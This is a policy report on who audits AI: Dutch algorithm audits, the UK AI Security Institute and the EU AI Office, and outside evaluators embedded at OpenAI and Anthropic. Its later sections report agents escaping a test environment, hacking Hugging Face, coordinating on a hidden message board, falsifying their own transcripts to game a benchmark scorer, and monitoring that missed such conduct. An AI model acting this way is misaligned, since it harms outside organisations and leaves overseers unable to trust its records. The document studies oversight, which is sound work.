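Others disputed the findings. The benefits office formally accepted the risks and pointed to the general safeguards around its IT systems, although the Court had criticised reliance on such safeguards. The Social Insurance Bank objected that the framework was designed mainly for self-learning AI, whereas its algorithm followed simple rules. This objection is unconvincing because the three algorithms that passed were also simple.

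The police objected more convincingly that the Court had tested their system against general privacy law, when a separate law governs police data. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius agreed, though she said nobody could predict whether using the right law would have led to a different result. The objection applies to the privacy findings, but not to the missing bias checks or weak IT controls. The police also argued that their system was low-risk because it forecasts crime by area and does not identify individuals. But extra policing can still affect the people who live in an area.

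The Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration directorate worrying and wanted the responsible minister to make them address the risks. By October 2022 the police were working through every point in the Court's assessment. The government added that the Court had rated 23 of the police's safeguards as effective, and that most of the others existed but were poorly documented. This is a fair complaint about a pass-or-fail result, but outsiders cannot verify undocumented safeguards. In November the minister reported that the police had begun an impact assessment and research into bias, but still maintained that the law did not require an assessment. The migration directorate was to have its own impact analysis, although the government doubted that a simple search function could be biased.

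These accounts of progress come mostly from the government and the audited organisations. The Court promised to follow up on all its recommendations. Its 2024 inquiry covered 433 AI systems, but in less depth, because it relied on what organisations reported about them.

### Why municipalities cannot easily copy the audit

Anyone can use the Court's framework, including a municipal audit office. Rotterdam's audit office had already examined the city's welfare model in 2021, but few local bodies could do the same. In *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), the data protection authority found that local and regional authorities use most of the AI systems in the Dutch public sector. Elected councils are supposed to control these systems with the help of audit offices, ombudsmen and the media, but all of them have limited capacity and expertise.

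A shortage of expertise is easier to work around than a shortage of capacity. A local auditor with no training in machine learning could ask for the supplier's contract, the list of people with access and the results of any bias test. But reading the answers, challenging them and going back for missing evidence takes staff time, and the framework has 47 questions, not counting the part on information security. A small audit office might do better to ask a dozen of them about the one system that affects residents most.

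Auditors may also find few documents to review. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) reports that smaller organisations often lag behind because they have little capacity to manage the risks of the AI they use. The authority rated the country's arrangements for governing and auditing algorithms as needing "heightened attention", the same rating as six months earlier. A document-based audit can establish that a municipality has no records of how it tests an algorithm, but not whether the algorithm treats residents fairly.

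## The UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office: hiring experts into government

Someone has to test an AI system to find out how it behaves rather than how well its owner has documented it. Two public bodies have set out to hire people who can test general-purpose AI models, which handle many kinds of task and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation that the British government founded in 2023, hired experts quickly but has no legal power over AI companies. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that has enforced the EU's AI Act for these models since August 2026, can order a company to open a model for testing but has few people to test it.

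### How many experts each body has

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited by Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. About half work in the two teams that enforce the act, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, which deals with the most capable models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety team had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

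The office has grown more slowly than the Commission planned. The original plan, from May 2024, was for more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. Around September 2025 the office had just over 125 and wanted 35 more by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In November, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire another 53. By the following July the office had grown by only about 20.

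More people may arrive in 2027. McNeil (2026) wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU was already adding 38 people, but Soares reports that this was a proposal dependent on the 2027 budget. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 contract posts, including some for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, and says the Commission may postpone or cancel the recruitment. If all 40 came and nobody left, the two enforcement teams would have about 112 people. Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030. Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, was asking for more than 200 before the rules for these models took effect in 2025.

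The AI Office also can't enforce the whole act. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) explains that the office covers AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and those that form part of the largest online platforms. National authorities are responsible for most others. Euronews (2025) reported that in May 2025 it was still unclear which authority would do this in at least half of the 27 member states. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says effective enforcement still depends on member states appointing these authorities properly and giving them enough resources. The EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027, which gives the authorities some more time.

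Giving the work to an existing regulator does not necessarily solve the problem. Euronews reports that Ireland's data protection authority grew from 213 staff in early 2024 to 251, but it received more than 11,000 new cases in the period its annual report covered. Such a regulator would need more staff to take on AI, or have to neglect other work.

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, compared with 72 people of all professions in the AI Office's two enforcement teams. According to Transformer, the institute had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also hired a prominent researcher, Paul Christiano, to lead its work on AI safety within months of its creation, according to CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces* (2024). However,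 one appointment is weak evidence of an organisation's capacity.

Neither European body can match what AI companies pay. In 2025 the AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, which are worth more than they appear because EU staff pay little tax. The British institute's 2026 advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, lists a salary of £65,000 to £145,000, the top of which is about $196,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used. Transformer reports that technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages. Before tax, someone earning $1 million would lose about four-fifths of it by moving to the institute's highest advertised salary, and more by moving to the AI Office.

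| | AI Security Institute | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | About 250 (August 2025) | 145 (July 2026) |
| Specialists | More than 100 technical staff | 72 people in two enforcement teams, not all technical |
| Advertised pay | £65,000 to £145,000 (2026) | $55,000 to $120,000 (2025) |
| Who can apply | People of nearly any nationality, for many technical posts | EU citizens |
| Access to models | By agreement with companies, often before release | By legal order since August 2026 |
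| Penalties | None | Fines, restrictions and recalls |

### How the British institute hired faster

The British civil service as a whole struggles to fill technical posts. The Committee of Public Accounts reported in 2025 that about half of the digital and data posts advertised in 2024 had gone unfilled. The institute did better partly because the government exempted it from some of the usual constraints.

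The most visible exemption concerns pay. The 2026 advertisement offers a researcher at the highest level a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395, which nearly doubles her salary without changing the civil service scale. The institute can offer this because the post is outside the government's normal pay framework for digital jobs. A regulator that must use that framework could not make the same offer without the finance ministry's help.

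Spending on technical staff is modest by government standards. If 100 technical staff earned £105,000 each, the middle of the advertised range, their salaries would total £10.5 million a year, or about 16% of the institute's £66 million annual budget. Pensions, computing and support staff would cost extra.

This pay is still far below industry's, so the institute has to offer researchers something else. It advertises access to models before their release, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish, and influence on how governments handle AI. It also hired respected people early, including Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, from OpenAI. These appointments probably made later ones easier, because good researchers often want to work with each other.

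The AI Office took much longer to fill its senior posts. Applications for its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty when Transformer wrote about it nine months later. The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, in July 2026. The office also lost junior candidates because they had to wait months, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Some took other jobs while the Commission was still processing their applications.

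The Commission's rules also limit who can apply. Candidates must be EU citizens, speak two official EU languages and pass the EU's standard recruitment tests. The new contracts last one year at first and six at most. There is also political pressure to balance nationalities, though probably no formal quota. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that there are very few European AI experts and that many of them prefer the United States, or European cities such as London and Paris, to Brussels. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025.

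The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office. The institute can concentrate on research, while the office also needs people who can write a legally sound decision and defend it in court. An excellent model tester may not want to spend a year assembling a case file. These legal duties explain why the office needs many lawyers, but not why it takes so long to hire an engineer.

### What the institute has found

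The institute tests leading models before and after their release. Its researchers examine how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, how easily users can get around its safeguards, and whether it behaves as its developer intended. They also study whether people could keep control of a model that behaved otherwise. A test of safeguards might use another AI system to rewrite a request the model should refuse, thousands of times, until the model answers a version that nobody could have identified by reading the developer's refusal policy.

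In December 2025 the institute reported that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. They were also helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them, according to *AI Security Institute*, a copy of the Wikipedia article hosted on Kris Yotam's wiki. Companies have since replaced those models with stronger ones, so the finding is better evidence of what the institute can measure than of what AI can do now. A minister could not have learned about the laboratory work from a company's description of its model, because finding out required someone to give people a task and watch what happened.

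The institute tells companies about weaknesses it finds in their safeguards and sometimes helps fix them. It also publishes research and gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, so that others can build on its work. Outsiders still have to trust it on some points, because it has access to unreleased models and company information that they don't.

In July 2026, during one of the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, a model misbehaved outside the test environment and affected people who had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which the institute published in October, reported that no harm had resulted and described how the institute replayed the scenario to study the model's behaviour. The model's developer published a separate assessment. The institute deserves credit for publishing, but it was reporting on its own test, and an overseer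 that runs risky experiments also needs outside review.

The institute's main weakness is that it can't compel companies to cooperate. No British law requires them to submit their models for testing, so the institute depends on their agreement, as do the outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. If it finds a serious fault, it can tell the company, warn ministers or publish its findings, but it can't delay the release. A company that disliked a report could also offer less access next time, though companies benefit from free expert testing and would look bad if they withdrew.

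### What the AI Office can demand

Christoph describes the AI Office's three main powers over the makers of general-purpose models as a sequence. The Office can first demand information, such as technical documentation and reports on the model. If this is not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company must provide access, which can include the source code. It can also start an evaluation after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise it.

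If the office finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to fix the problem. In extreme cases, it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A company can avoid some of these measures by promising changes, and the Commission can make those promises legally binding.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million limit therefore applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's owner, at more than €9 billion.

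Before August 2026 the Commission had to rely on goodwill, much as the British institute does. Anthropic, for example, voluntarily offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. With its new powers, the Commission no longer needs such offers, but it still needs people who know which tests to run and how to interpret the results. The Scientific Panel can help, and the Commission also lists the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency among the expert bodies around the AI Office. But the panel first met only shortly before enforcement began.

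The more companies a team of 38 safety specialists tries to watch, the less attention it can give each one. By September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the rules. If the team divided its time equally among them, each would get about one and a half people, compared with seven or eight if it concentrated on the five most capable developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and campaign group, recommends this kind of concentration. But a smaller company with poor safeguards might then receive almost no attention.

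### The first four months of enforcement

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent model makers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Makers of the most capable models had to answer additional questions about how they were meeting their duties on systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm). Mätzler, whose firm represents model makers in the EU, thinks the office now expects them to have their documentation ready, after a period in which it had been very cooperative.

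Two incidents that summer were harder for the office to handle. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three other organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether any affected organisations were in the EU.

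The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it sent questions and is assessing the replies. This has not yet led to a model evaluation or a fine.

It is unclear whether the act covers what happened, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers have questioned that reading. A research exemption is useful because it lets companies find dangerous behaviour in a test without breaking the law. But it makes less sense when a test harms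 an outside company such as Hugging Face, which did not agree to take part in the research.

If the lawyers are right, the AI Office's powers will be weakest before a model is released, when the company knows least about how it behaves. The British institute often gets access to models at this stage, but only because companies allow it. Voluntary access may therefore remain useful to European governments even though the Commission now has legal powers.

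Critics want the office to move faster. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Voss thinks enforcement is "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods don't suit such fast changes. Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Four months is too short to judge results, since the Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act came two years after it opened the investigation. But the office has already shown that it was willing to ask questions promptly. A harder test will be whether it orders access to a model when it doubts the answers.

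### Which audits a government should do itself

Governments could leave the testing to private firms and check only the results. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines whether they should by looking at nine auditing systems in other industries, including aircraft certification, medical software approval, audits of company accounts and cybersecurity checks at nuclear power plants.

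Stein and colleagues divided an audit into three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In civil aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only supervise the auditors. Stein and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the audit's "criticality", which is higher if a failure could seriously harm outsiders, if experts are unsure how large the risks are, if checking a company's claims is expensive, and if the auditor has to see sensitive information. The auditor's independence matters more in more critical audits, and a public body depends least on the company for its income.

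Less critical audits should go to whoever already has the staff, skills and access, because efficiency matters more for them. The choice also depends on the number of companies, since a public body can test the models of a few developers itself but would need private help with hundreds.

For AI, this reasoning supports using different evaluators for different checks. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need white-box or partial access to a model's workings. An evaluator who can see inside a model may learn trade secrets, or how to make it dangerous. Private firms could handle black-box tests and audits of a company's management and security, under public supervision, because other industries already have auditors for such work. For instance, a government might hire an accounting firm to check who can copy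 a model's files, and use its own scientists to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this. The AI Office has 72 enforcement staff, well below that number. The British institute is closer, although it is not a regulator. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is rough, since the size of an industry is an imperfect guide to how many audits it needs.

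A more basic objection is that they studied who does the audits, not how well the audits work. They assume that a system is likely to be effective when the type of auditor suits the type of risk, but an industry's auditing customs may also reflect lobbying. Their example of strong public involvement is aviation, where Boeing lobbied for decades for the right to certify more of its own work. This contributed to the 737 MAX disasters, according to von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila. An aviation regulator formally responsible for every step could still depend on the manufacturer for much of what it knew.

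The case for having public bodies test the riskiest models holds despite this objection, partly because an AI company cannot replace the AI Office the way X replaced an auditor that had criticised it. But public employment only solves the problem of who pays the tester. The office still needs its own way to find out whether a company's account is complete.

### When the overseer knows only what the company tells it

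Von Knebel calls this problem "information capture". A company can cause it by giving a regulator more complicated material than it can assess, or by sharing only the evidence that supports the company's case. The regulator then makes decisions that suit the company because it cannot independently check what the company tells it. Von Knebel distinguishes this from capture through money or future jobs, and from "cultural" capture, in which regulators come to see people in the industry as colleagues whose good opinion they want.

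Suppose a company runs 40 safety tests on a model, and the model fails six. The company sends the regulator detailed reports on 25 tests the model passed. Every report is accurate, but the regulator sees a failure rate of zero instead of 15%. Asking for more detail about those 25 tests would not reveal the failures. If the regulator instead chose ten of the 40 tests at random and ran them itself, it would have about an 85% chance of including at least one that the model fails. A small team could do that, provided the regulator knew about all 40 tests and had access to the model.

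Both conditions are hard to meet. The AI Office can order access, but it relies on the company to supply the list of tests. The Commission can also interview the company's employees during an investigation, and the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for them to report violations. Businesses that build products on a model have a separate channel. An employee who reports that the company ran 40 tests, not 25, could save the office months of work.

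Von Knebel first recommends building expertise inside government, with competitive pay and a budget for commissioning independent assessments. He cites the British institute as a model. He also recommends using several sources of outside advice, so that the regulator does not depend on one. Finally, he suggests paying public interest groups to prepare evidence, as Canada's energy regulator does. This would help organisations that know about a problem but can't afford the technical work to demonstrate it.

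Advisory panels are a cheap way to bring in knowledge, but their membership can be unbalanced. An EU expert group that drew up ethics guidelines for AI had only four ethicists among its 52 members, and one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". Von Knebel proposes requiring balanced membership and having regulators disclose their meetings with companies and their reasons for accepting or rejecting advice. Two Peruvian regulators already publish a table of the comments they receive with their responses. Publishing this information lets a rival or a campaign group notice a claim that nobody has challenged, though it can't reveal what a company left out.

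The hardest remedy to apply is a "cooling-off" period of at least two years before a regulator's employee can work for a company she used to oversee. The evidence on whether such moves corrupt regulators is mixed. Von Knebel cites research in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, perhaps because toughness showed competence. He also cites evidence that commissioners who later joined an industry became more favourable to it in their last year in office.

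A long ban would discourage the people governments are struggling to hire, as von Knebel recognises. The AI Office's new contracts make this worse because they last six years at most. A specialist who took one would give up a much higher salary for a temporary post, and then be barred from the companies most likely to hire her. If the Commission wants a two-year ban, it would do better to also offer permanent posts or pay people during the ban.

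## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working through a hacking benchmark broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Three people carried out the only outside investigation, at OpenAI's request. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices and published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August. It describes the terms they worked under in enough detail for readers to judge how independent the inquiry was.

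### The terms of the inquiry

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed to their behaviour. The first six resemble questions that METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Both sides agreed not to cover whether OpenAI's safeguards or its response had been good enough, or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

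OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. By its own account, agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May and kept compromising its systems after 13 July, but the investigators had to leave all of that out. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, but checking this claim was also outside the investigation's scope.

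The original plan was a two-day visit. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. Each transcript recorded what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote along the way. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them many more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. It also gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth but could not run tests on the main model, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using.

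A reviewer who gets all her records from the company needs a way to check whether they are complete. The investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for each sender's transcript. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were the senders of well over 95% of the relevant messages. If missing agents had sent as many as 5%, a sample of 100 would almost certainly have included at least one of their messages.

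METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave the investigators free credits to analyse the data with its models. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth, or more than $20,000 per investigator per day.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information in the report except an outline of the terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out.

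### What the investigators found

OpenAI had revealed on 5 August that the agents had coordinated through a secret message board, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators added that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to get the benchmark answers, though many press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the benchmark. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had done so in the permitted way. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

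The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Agents created false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these were small, obvious trials, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. This is a problem for oversight because companies and outside evaluators rely on such records to find out what an agent did.

In answer to OpenAI's question, the investigators found that the benchmark had contributed. Its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible by the intended method, and agents given such tasks tend to look for ways to cheat. This conclusion suits OpenAI because it spreads the blame, but the evidence for it is good. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%.

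In a separate report published the same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. It deserves credit for publishing this, but the investigators did not see its report in advance and had no mandate to check it.

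### Using AI to analyse AI

The investigators could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Even if each had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, reading them all would have taken three people more than ten years of full-time work.

They therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues call these agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of the data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, its summary of a plainly deceptive act did not make the deception clear. The investigators never caught it lying to them, but they doubted they would have noticed. They checked samples of its work,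 which came to more than a thousand pages.

Some of their findings are therefore firmer than others. The number of messages is easier to establish than what the agents were thinking. For example, the investigators report that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. A model from another developer might have been a safer assistant, though OpenAI might not have wanted to show its confidential records to a competitor's model.

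### How independent the investigators were

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. They knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and they write that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. In response to OpenAI's comments on drafts, they also made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone, but they stand by their substantive claims.

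Critics think the terms gave OpenAI credit for an independent inquiry without subjecting it to the scrutiny of one. OpenAI decided which period the investigators could examine, supplied the evidence and edited the result, and it can decline to invite them next time. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the inquiry's restrictions as a sign that nobody has settled how much authority an auditor should have.

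Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the companies, has too few staff, and that companies can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

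METR argues in its defence that companies share this information voluntarily and will stop if openness only brings them trouble. The investigators also note that OpenAI answered their questions readily and gave them more data when asked. This is a good argument for having done the inquiry, since the public would otherwise know much less, but it does not help readers identify which sentences the investigators softened.

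METR refuses a fee, which removes one reason to be lenient, but it could still lose access. By Bawn's test of credibility, METR's criticism of a company therefore deserves more weight than its praise.

### Anthropic's access for METR

The investigators arrived after the Hugging Face incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to be present much earlier, because testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the attack. The main model involved was never going to be released, so even the British AI Security Institute's pre-release tests might never have covered it. Outsiders also need to see how a company monitors the models it uses internally, which they cannot learn just by testing a model.

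In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators from METR. The six embedded evaluators work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use the company's internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. It also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company. Its evaluators include SecureBio and Accenture, the consultancy that helped Rotterdam build its welfare model.

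METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

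### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge of employee-level access in September 2026. Later that month, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors disclose them, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). This delay makes sense when a finding would show people how to get around a safeguard, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that the company neglected a precaution.

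In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The other terms differ by assessor.

Of the outside evaluators, the nonprofit Transluce has described its terms most fully, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception in its models. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

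Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was also used only internally. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it could not tell the public, only the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive an unredacted copy of the findings. The committee sits above OpenAI's managers but is still part of the organisation.

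Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and plans two public reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for two weeks, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the system's logs, to publish this. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work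 an essential part of the pilot.

METR has more freedom to choose what to look for, but only within one training run, OpenAI's largest so far using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

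| | Hugging Face inquiry | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Six days | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Who chooses the questions | Both sides agreed on seven; OpenAI set the dates | METR assesses risk within a broad role that Anthropic proposed | Agreed topics; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| Who controls access | OpenAI, on request | Anthropic, which has granted access close to an employee's | OpenAI, within an agreed scope |
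| Who may publish | The investigators | METR, without a veto by Anthropic | The assessors, but Transluce may publish nothing on internal-only models |
| What the company may cut | Any non-public information except an outline of the terms | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |

Many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge but welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to let outside evaluators in. Both judgements seem right. The agreements are pilots, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with broader access in early 2027.

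### What readers of a public report cannot see

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models is low, and keeps a fuller version for internal use. METR has read both versions of the August 2026 report, and its reviews are the best available evidence of how much a public version can hide.

The first review, published on 20 October, covers the risk that models might act against their developer's intentions when the stakes are high. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because they judged that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

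They also found that examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring of its models look weaker than the public evidence did. This can happen without a false statement. Suppose a company reports that its monitoring caught 95 of 100 planted incidents but withholds descriptions of the five it missed. The public would see the same 95% whatever those five were. The monitoring is good if they were all extremely subtle, but a specialist would trust it much less if one was a model openly copying passwords.

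Even experts outside Anthropic could not have discovered this from the public report. METR's reviewers worked only from the internal report, before the new access applied to them, so they could not see what Anthropic's staff had left out.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or cut any part of it, and it cut nothing. In November it redacted much more of an assessment that involved far more access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

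METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, though the evaluators would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. They say that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. They could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, and they included a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

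A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The private report again differed somewhat from the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, which is consistent with the public statement, though a reader of that statement could easily have assumed a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

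Anthropic says its redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because detailed evidence of what speeds up AI research would also help rivals, and the most informative evidence may help them most. A city, by contrast, can publish its model's error profile without revealing how to build the model.

The redactions mattered because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other specialists might have read it differently. Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, had made a similar argument before the assessment came out, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that the science of measuring whether humans could lose control of AI is still young and has no settled methods, so companies should release the evidence so that the public does not have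 to rely on an evaluator's opaque judgement.

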